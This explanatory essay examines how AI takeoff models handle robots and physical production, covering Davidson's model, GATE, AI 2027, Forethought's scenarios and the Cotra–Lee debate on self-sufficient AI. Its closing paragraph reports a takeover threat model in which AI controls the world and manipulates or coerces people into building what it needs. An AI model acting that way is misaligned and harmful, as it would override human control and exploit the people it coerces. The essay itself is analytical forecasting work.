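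Suppose each machine can build 0.8 machines a year, the economy uses half its output to expand, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows by 30% a year (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1) and doubles about every 2.6 years. This growth needs no new technology or additional workers. If better technology also raises the number of machines each machine can build, growth keeps accelerating.

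Land and other natural resources could slow this growth. Trammell and Korinek note that these resources receive less than 5% of income today. In a version of their model where that share stays at 5%, growth no longer accelerates forever, but it is still more than ten times as fast as before. If technology improved by 1% a year, for example, the economy would grow by about 20% a year instead of 1.5%. They don't estimate how likely full automation is or when it might happen.

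Many economists who expect slow growth would accept that full automation changes the result. Jones and Tonetti's model gives explosive growth if machines eventually do every task, but if people always have to do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of such tasks include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring an old building.

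Only the last of these has much to do with building fabs or power plants. As Binder says, whether AI can replace babysitters makes no difference to how fast an industrial economy can grow. Trammell and Korinek's review includes a model in which machines can replace workers in making machines but not in making everything that people consume. The number of machines can then grow rapidly while the shortage of human labour holds back consumption. An economy measured by consumption could therefore look sluggish even while the number of factories and power plants was doubling every few years.

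## How takeoff models represent physical work

Most forecasts of how long a takeoff would last come from a quantitative model. Binder's model of an automated economy includes the number of robots, but the best-known models of AI takeoff don't. A forecast of three years might therefore mean three years until AI can do all desk work, or three years until machines can build fabs without people. To tell which, a reader has to know which tasks AI takes over in the model, how the supply of chips, factories and energy grows, whether the model includes robots, and what would change if they came late.

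### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published his Full Takeoff Model with Open Philanthropy in 2023. He measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if companies could put it to work profitably within a year if they made it a priority, and if there were enough chips to run as many copies as the work requires.

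In Davidson's model, AI progress depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. His best guess is that training an AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do a fifth of them, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In his simulation, closing this gap would take about 12 years through human investment alone, but takes about five when AI also helps with research and makes the economy richer. He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.

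In this model, Davidson counts any part of a job as cognitive if somebody could do it remotely or does it with their brain. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive work includes looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do from one second to the next. An AI that could do all of this could presumably steer a robot plumber, but somebody would still have to build the robot.

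The weights do not fully separate cognitive work from physical work. Davidson values the 20% milestone at about $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of what people worldwide earn from work, including physical work. He notes that including physical work makes the figure a bit high.

Davidson's model assigns a fixed share of the tasks in producing goods and in hardware research to machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks. Unlimited AI working with today's equipment could therefore raise GDP only about sixfold, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, or about fourfold, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. It could make hardware research at most about 100 times faster. Davidson calls these limits a wild guess.

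A sixfold increase is about two and a half doublings, after which the economy needs more equipment and, in the model, can invest in it. But once AI can do every cognitive task, production no longer needs human workers, and chips and existing equipment are enough to build the next factory. That is realistic only if robots can do the physical part of every job by then. The model has no variable for what robots can do because it puts robots and warehouses in the same category.

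Davidson estimated growth in the chip supply from the industry's recent sales growth, the time it takes to build a fab, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. He settled on worldwide chip spending doubling about every three years, plus any growth AI adds by speeding up the economy. Early in the takeoff, developers can gain much more from moving existing chips into one huge training run than from growth in the chip supply. Davidson expects that run's share of the world's chips to triple every year, without requiring new fabs, until it reaches a cap.

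His simplest calculation, which leaves out help from AI, gives an idea of how much new fabs matter. Once the largest training run has reached its maximum share of the world's chips, its effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, so the remaining three orders of magnitude take about seven and a half years. Growth in chip spending contributes only about 0.1 of the 0.4. If fabs stopped expanding and spending stayed flat, the same progress would take ten years, about a third longer.

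A delay in robotics would have little effect on Davidson's main result, because that result is about what AI could do, not what people have built with it. None of the seven inputs he ranks as most important for takeoff speed concerns equipment or manual labour.

The lack of robots casts much more doubt on Davidson's results for the economy. Two years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time of world output is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7 years. Davidson already thinks these rates are too fast for a different reason, because his model has no delays in putting AI to use. Even with robots that can do every job, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double in the fastest version of Binder's transition.

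Davidson also expected superintelligence to arrive less than a year after AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His main reason was fast software progress, but he added that AI would already be designing chips, getting more out of existing fabs and speeding up the construction of new ones. Construction requires physical work. He didn't expect long delays in using AI for chip production, because the industry doesn't deal with the public and so faces less regulation and distrust. Fabs may adopt AI software without long delays, but they would still have to test a robot technician for months.

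In the same report, Davidson adjusted the model's results using his own judgement. He put the median at three years but widened the 80% range to between 0.3 and 20 years. A sudden jump in progress could shorten a takeoff, while gathering data, deploying AI and moving people into new jobs would lengthen it.

In Davidson's 2023 model, equipment accumulated as the economy grew. His later work at Forethought describes three feedback loops and treats chip production as a separate loop that needs robots. He has also become more optimistic about software. In 2023, he assumed that AI algorithms would double in efficiency every two and a half years until investment picked up, which he considered conservative. By 2025, he and Hadshar were assuming a year or less. Both changes widen the gap between the software and physical parts of a takeoff.

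### GATE's single line of tasks

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the world economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary equipment to make people as well off as possible over time. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, which raises output and lets the planner invest more in AI.

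A simple rule determines how many tasks AI can do. Let f be that share, f₀ the share at the start, and T the effective compute at which AI can do everything. C is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for letting the AI think for longer. Automation starts to rise when C reaches T divided by 10^d, and from there until C reaches T

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [d − log₁₀(T/C)] / d

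Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and d is 4. Each tenfold increase in C then adds 22.5 percentage points, so AI can do 55% of tasks when C is a hundredth of T and all of them when C reaches T.

GATE orders all tasks from simplest to most complex, and AI becomes able to do them in that order. The model distinguishes physical tasks, such as laying a cable, from cognitive ones, such as drafting a contract, only by their place in the order. Once AI reaches a task, the planner can assign computing power to it as "digital workers", which can fully replace people. AI in GATE can therefore do physical work without anyone building robots.

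*GATE*, Epoch's model, does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. The researchers think the distinction is likely to be especially important, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and digital workers may need different inputs for physical tasks. They left it out because it would make the model harder to compute, and because nobody had good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or what it takes for robots to do them. The model also leaves out training data, which they note can be especially costly for tasks that involve a body or physical experiments.

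Their treatment of chips is much more detailed. A small order costs the normal price, but the price rises steeply if the planner tries to expand the world's computing power quickly. As a multiple of the normal price, the cost is

m = [(1 + ag)^k − 1] / (kag)

where g is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, and a and k determine how severe the bottlenecks are. To take an example with a = 1 and k = 3, adding half as much computing power as already exists costs 1.6 times the normal price. Adding as much again costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 4.3 times. The stock also loses about 30% a year as chips fail or become obsolete.

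*GATE* justifies these steep costs partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years it estimates between starting to build a fab and starting production. But under the formula, a planner who pays enough gets the chips immediately, whereas a real company has to wait for the fab to be built. Epoch's researchers say the formula may not fully capture constraints on electricity and advanced chip manufacturing. The model also has a hard limit based on heat, but it is set at the amount of computing that 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power, which is far too high to matter for the first few rounds of new fabs.

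Factories and other equipment also cost more when the planner expands them quickly. But a shortage of equipment limits output less in GATE than in Davidson's model, because extra labour can always partly make up for it. If equipment earns 30% of income and labour earns the rest, giving every task a hundred times as much human or digital labour makes the same factories produce 25 times as much (100^0.7). In Davidson's model, they could never produce more than about six times as much. The difference comes from the choice of formula, since neither model is based on direct evidence of what a factory full of AI could do.

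GATE cannot directly model a delay that affects only robots, because raising T delays desk work as well. An optional setting makes the planner allow for the possibility that automation will stop partway, which reduces investment, but AI still eventually automates every task in the simulation. A user could treat the last 40% of tasks to be automated as the physical ones. In the example above, AI would then master all physical work while its training compute grew about 60-fold. This would delay the automation of physical work but still tie robots' progress to the size of the largest training run, whereas real robots also depend on gears, touch sensors and factories.

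Epoch's researchers say the model might also underestimate growth because it has no technological progress outside AI. Its digital workers never invent a better machine tool or a cheaper power plant, for example. On the other hand, the standard settings make growth faster by letting people move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch's own predictions. It recommends GATE for studying general patterns and considers the exact numbers much less reliable. Even the general patterns need careful interpretation for questions about robots, because GATE assumes that physical and mental work follow the same path.

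### AI 2027 and the later AI Futures model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combines a forecast with a story. The forecast starts with an AI that can do the work of the best programmers at an AI company, and estimates how much this system and its successors would speed up AI research. The median time from that point to superintelligence is about a year, and the calculation does not include robots.

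AI 2027 describes a rapid expansion of robot production. Once AI is superintelligent, the United States and China set up special economic zones, and car factories switch to making robots. Companies expect to produce a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, including humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised factory machines. In the version where the race continues, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

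A million robots a month is 12 million a year. That is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030, and the story reaches it more than two years earlier. The story's figure includes other kinds of machines, and a superintelligence is running the factories. But its claim about manufacturing is still much bolder than anything in the forecast and needs its own evidence.

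If robots took five years longer, the forecast date for superintelligence would stay the same. The zones full of robots would come later, along with anything else in the story that depends on them. Finding the robot build-up implausible is therefore little reason to reject the software forecast.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published another model that follows AI research from automated coding to superintelligence. It treats the growth of computing power as given. It leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy, though the project's researchers accept that these might make a difference within as little as a year. If they are right, the model would underestimate the speed of a longer takeoff. The error would be smaller if physical automation came late.

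### Software on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025) hold the number of chips constant and ask how far AI could improve through software alone. Forethought cites their central estimate that each doubling of the cognitive effort put into software produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Values across that range give very different results in the simplest version of such a model. This version assumes that every doubling in the efficiency of AI software also doubles the research that AI can do, and that the first doubling takes two months. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about a year. At 3.6, the same gain takes five months. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so the fourth alone takes nearly four years.

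Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Slow robotics progress can't delay the explosion in their model, because the model includes no physical construction.

Delays in robotics would matter more if software ran out of improvements early. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that greater chip production could add about five orders of magnitude using energy collected on Earth. But in one of its scenarios, a software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude and is followed by slower growth driven by chip technology and production. A software-only model can't be used to estimate the timing of that later stage, and it leaves out the new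 chips people would keep making in the meantime.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also deals with AI research. In a note for METR (2026), two of its nine authors describe it as a series of simple models of how AI might accelerate AI R&D. They want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow even faster than they have over the past five years. An answer would help settle whether a takeoff needs much more hardware, but not when the first fab would be built without people.

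### Errors in both directions

A model without robots can overestimate or underestimate growth, depending on what it assumes instead. If AI learns manual tasks at the same pace as desk work, as in GATE, physical production takes off too early. Davidson's formula for partial automation suggests how large the error could be. In the United States, 44% of workers are in manual occupations. If AI did all but that share of the economy's tasks, output could rise at most about 12-fold (1/0.44³), even with enough equipment. That limit would not apply if AI could do the manual tasks too.

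The opposite mistake is to assume that chip production will always grow at its past rate. Suppose it doubles every three years with human workers and every 18 months once robots can do all the work. The table compares growth in production if such robots arrive after four years with growth under the two simpler assumptions.

| Assumption | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 9 years |
|---|---|---|
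| The past trend continues | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| Robots take over after 4 years | 4 times | 25 times |
| Robots do all the work from the start | 10 times | 64 times |

The modeller who ignores the delay overestimates production by a factor of two and a half in both columns. The past trend is fairly accurate after five years but gives less than a third of the right figure after nine, and the error keeps growing. Holding hardware to its past trend is therefore reasonable for a takeoff that lasts a year or two, but could be badly wrong over a decade.

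In this example, a four-year wait for robots sets chip production back by only two years, because people keep building fabs in the meantime. The setback would be longer if robots sped up production more, since each year without them would mean more lost growth. If robots could double production every year, for instance, the same wait would set production back by two years and eight months.

Davidson's 2023 model makes two errors about physical work. Its economy grows as if AI needed no robots, and its starting estimate for chip spending is based on industries that relied on human workers. These errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out fully.

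A modeller could fix the first error by modelling physical tasks separately and requiring a robot for every digital worker assigned to them. Factories would need time and parts to build each robot. This would also help with the second error, because robots could speed up chip production once there were enough of them. Epoch's researchers had little data for such a model in early 2025, but Denain and Rivière's production estimates and Binder's figures for the cost of robot labour now provide a starting point. The hardest input to choose would still be the date when robots can do the work.

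The table compares how the existing forecasts deal with physical work.

| Model or scenario | Tasks AI automates | Growth of chips, factories and energy | Robots | If physical automation comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Cognitive tasks, including the decisions in manual jobs | Chip spending doubles about every 3 years, or faster if the economy speeds up; equipment grows through investment; energy isn't separate | Not separate from other equipment | Little change to the 2.9-year median; much slower economic growth |
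| *GATE* | All tasks, in order of complexity | Faster expansion of chips and equipment costs more; energy supply isn't separate | None | Can't be tested directly; growth is probably too fast |
| *AI 2027*, forecast | AI research | No robot-driven growth | None | No change to the date of superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, story | Eventually all work | Converted car factories and special economic zones | A million a month by mid-2028 | The industrial build-up comes later |
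| AI Futures model (December 2025) | AI research | Computing power follows a given path | None | Little change |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Software research | Chips stay fixed | None | No change to the software explosion; growth afterwards isn't covered |

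## Which parts of a takeoff a robotics delay would hold back

A takeoff would bring smarter AI, more computing power, faster physical production and eventually AI that can keep itself going without people. These changes could arrive years apart because they depend on robots to very different degrees. A developer can make AI smarter by improving its software on existing chips, but AI that had to keep running without people would need machines to do every physical job it depends on.

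### Smarter AI

Forethought estimated how far each feedback loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits, and how likely each loop is to keep accelerating.

| Loop | Room to grow (orders of magnitude) | Chance of acceleration, alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 6 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production, using energy collected on Earth | 5 | 80% | 90% |

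Forethought calls all these numbers very rough. It counts about three orders of magnitude as one jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so software alone could yield about four such jumps.

The software figure is based on an assumption that the first AI as capable as the best people will take about 10^29 calculations to train. A person learns with roughly 10^24, so software could become five orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought adds seven more for learning methods better than the brain's, so more than half of the total has no working example behind it. Even the comparison with the brain may overstate the possible gain, because it counts what a person learns in a lifetime but not what evolution built in.

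The 50% chance comes from research on how much extra effort it takes to make AI more efficient. Estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. Progress accelerates only if the true value is above one, and the range includes values above and below one.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether today's AI already makes the loop strong enough for AI progress to speed up without more people or chips. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. In recent years algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about a doubling of effort. For progress to speed up, the extra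 4.5 points would therefore have to at least double the productivity of AI research, which is about 15% a point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain.

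Even 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and they cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster staff also don't raise research output in proportion, because experiments need computing power too. But the rate may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold, it would be 9%. In a note for METR, two members of the team call their estimate very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

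These results are compatible with Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, because that estimate is for AI that does all the research, while the 9% is for AI that helps people do it.

AI companies' own figures show that researchers are using AI far more than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. According to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) discusses on his blog, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. AI's judgement is also improving. When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

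Heavy use doesn't prove that AI is finding important new ideas. The Decoder describes a test in which METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on speeding up the training of a small language model. The models started from a version that a public project had already heavily optimised, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that several well-known researchers think AI has so far found only the easiest improvements.

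The software loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's share to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency could at most double.

A bigger problem for a software explosion on today's chips is that some algorithms may help only when developers also have more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

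C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 10,000 leaves C at 100, but also raising T to 20 brings C to 400. Some people think recent research shows conclusively that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. Developers may have found such algorithms only because they kept buying more chips, and might find other kinds if the supply stopped growing. But if the pattern is permanent, smarter AI will eventually depend on new chip factories, so slow robotics could hold it back too.

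AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. It learns fastest on tasks that can be tested quickly and with few resources, such as making a program run faster, so an explosion in software research could leave it with superhuman programming skills but mediocre control of a robot hand.

### When software stalls early

Forethought describes three scenarios, which differ mainly in how far software gets by itself.

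In the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs can't keep AI progress accelerating without automated chip production. At first, AI improves only about as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. Growth eventually speeds up until doubling times are months or less, because there is so much room left to grow. Robots matter most in this scenario, because even AI far smarter than people would have to wait for the industrial expansion.

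In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion adds about three orders of magnitude, or one GPT-sized jump, and then slows. That might be enough to produce AI well beyond human ability at many tasks. Further progress then depends on more and better chips. People could live with very capable AI for years while the physical industry caught up, and slow robotics would lengthen that period.

In the rapid scenario, a software explosion produces gains of at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI improves technology so much that chip production speeds up before the software gains run out. A robotics delay would then matter much less, provided the AI could also solve robotics.

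Forethought's estimates also imply a roughly 15% chance that acceleration would have to wait for automated chip production, assuming that adding a feedback loop never makes acceleration less likely. There is a 50% chance that software alone is enough, and a 25% chance that acceleration takes chip technology as well. In the remaining 10%, progress doesn't accelerate even with all three.

The 15% understates how often robots would matter because it excludes the bumpy scenario, in which software progress accelerates but soon stalls. Even so, on these numbers an explosion in AI capabilities is more likely to start without robots than to need them.

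### More computing power

The supply of computing power is already growing quickly without general-purpose robots, though robots could make it grow faster.

If production of advanced wafers grows by 14% a year, the SEMI forecast that the Samsung engineer used, annual output will be 1.9 times as high after five years. If robots doubled production every year, it would be 32 times as high. The difference is a factor of about 17, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

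A gain of 1.2 orders of magnitude would transform the chip industry, but it is only a tenth of the gain Forethought estimates for software. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that pace this gain equals about 15 months of AI progress. It would matter more if software stalled after three orders of magnitude, because it would then be 40% as large as the software gain.

The example exaggerates what robots could do in the first five years, because production could hardly start doubling before new fabs were ready.

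But 14% is also a poor guide to the growth of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would reach 98 times its starting level after five years, three times the multiple in the robot example.

| What grows | Growth per year | After five years |
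|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers, SEMI's forecast | 14% | 1.9 times |
| EUV machines, if ASML's planned pace continued | About 25% | 3.1 times |
| Wafers, if robots doubled production every year | 100% | 32 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, at the recent pace | 150% | 98 times |

AI computing power is growing much faster than wafer production because chipmakers are switching production to AI and each new generation of chips does more. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. These figures measure computing power in calculations per second. Epoch AI found that computing power measured this way grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also includes memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

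This pace may not last. According to Epoch AI, growth was about sixfold in 2023, and there are weak signs that it is still slowing. Once chipmakers have switched most of their capacity to AI, growth will have to come from more wafers and better chips.

Suppose the switch is complete, wafer production grows by 14% a year, and the computing power from each wafer doubles every two years. Total output of computing power then grows 11-fold in five years. If robots double wafer production every year, it grows about 180-fold. Better chip designs raise both totals by the same factor, so robots still add about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

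Chip designs have a lot of room to improve without robots. Forethought thinks today's basic technology could become about 100 times better. The full improvement of six orders of magnitude would take chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics allows for an ordinary computing step. In the past, each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. But that research included laboratory equipment and experiments, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less.

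The supply of computing power can therefore grow a lot before a lack of robots becomes the main problem. Over several decades, robots would make an enormous difference. Chip production would take about 17 years to grow by Forethought's five orders of magnitude if it doubled every year, but 88 years if it grew 14% a year.

### Faster physical production

AI could speed up factories and construction sites by directing human workers before robots are ready, but this would be a one-time gain. For production to keep doubling, machines would have to do nearly all the physical work, so a robotics delay would directly hold back an industrial explosion.

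In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is consistent with Forethought giving chip production a higher chance of acceleration. If they are right, slow robotics would delay the part of a takeoff most likely to sustain itself once it began.

A delay would also affect which countries have power during a takeoff. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a software explosion would favour American companies. Better chip technology would give influence to countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought expects automated production to spread power more widely, giving important roles to countries that can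 expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. A longer delay in robotics could therefore let the owners of existing chips keep their advantage for longer.

### AI that no longer needs people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI. A population of AI systems would be self-sufficient if, together with the chips, robots and industry that support it, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died.

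Such a population could at first run more copies on existing chips by using smaller models or more efficient code. But it would have to repair its power plants and replace its chips. At the rate of loss assumed in Epoch AI's GATE model, half of the world's computing power would be gone in about two years, though obsolete chips would still work. To grow, the population would have to mine quartz, make wafers, build data centres, and find new materials and energy sources when the old ones ran short.

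Whether AI could sustain itself without people depends on how many robots people have already put to work, as well as on its skills. If everyone died while people were still doing the work at power plants, AI that knew how to run the plants might not be able to build robots before the electricity failed.

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In their debate, Lee put the chance of this happening within twenty years below 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10% to 20%. His median estimate is fifty years.

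Cotra's forecast relies on AI research moving quickly. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to be able to continue AI research without people, however slowly, within the next couple of years. A couple of years later, losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and within another year human researchers would only get in the way. She expects the resulting AI to learn new skills, including robot control, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mainly be deploying AI widely enough and manufacturing enough robots.

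Lee can accept most of this. Cotra recalls him writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts are about robots' bodies and how long a working technology takes to spread. About six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that brought people lunch. They worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

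An AI chip is worth much more than a lunch delivery, so chipmakers have a stronger reason to overcome such problems. But Lee wonders whether replacing a fab's workers would increase its output much.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that can do what people do to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra thinks AI could get by with millions. If humanoid production doubled every year from about 16,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made a total of five million by 2033 and 100 million by 2037. That four-year difference can't account for the forty-year gap between Lee's and Cotra's forecasts.

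Most of the gap must come from when that steady growth begins and whether the robots last. Cotra agrees that extrapolating production makes sense only if the robots are good enough. Lee thinks today's humanoids aren't good enough and that nobody can predict when they will be. He also suspects that some human abilities, such as healing a cut finger, might need a completely different technology. Similarly, aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

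Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or culture would delay the use of capable AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She expects earlier AI to have automated much of the industry already, so companies could quickly add the newest systems. That is hard to reconcile with how long fabs take to build and perfect, unless companies build most of the automated fabs before AI is fully capable. Her ten-year forecast leaves about five years after AI surpasses human researchers. That could be enough if companies automate physical work in parallel, but it leaves little time for a second attempt if the first robots wear out.

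They also disagree about how many people AI would need in the meantime. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave 300,000 people, and getting down to 3,000 would mean automating 99.99%. Cotra finds a number that low plausible, but Lee thinks the remaining jobs are too scattered for that. He expects companies to keep using specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest.

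Cotra would like somebody to count the people, machines and power plants that AI needs now and track how the numbers change. Lee would watch humanoids in particular. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained hard to replace.

Biology might offer a way around the shortage of robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. These might eventually resemble bacteria, copying themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This would take far fewer robots than rebuilding the industrial economy, but people or robots would still have to do the experiments. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

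AI that wanted to survive human extinction would have to become self-sufficient first, so slow robotics might postpone that danger, but it offers less protection against a takeover. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work, and could manipulate or coerce some of them into building what it needed. If it needed only a few thousand people, it might find enough willing helpers.
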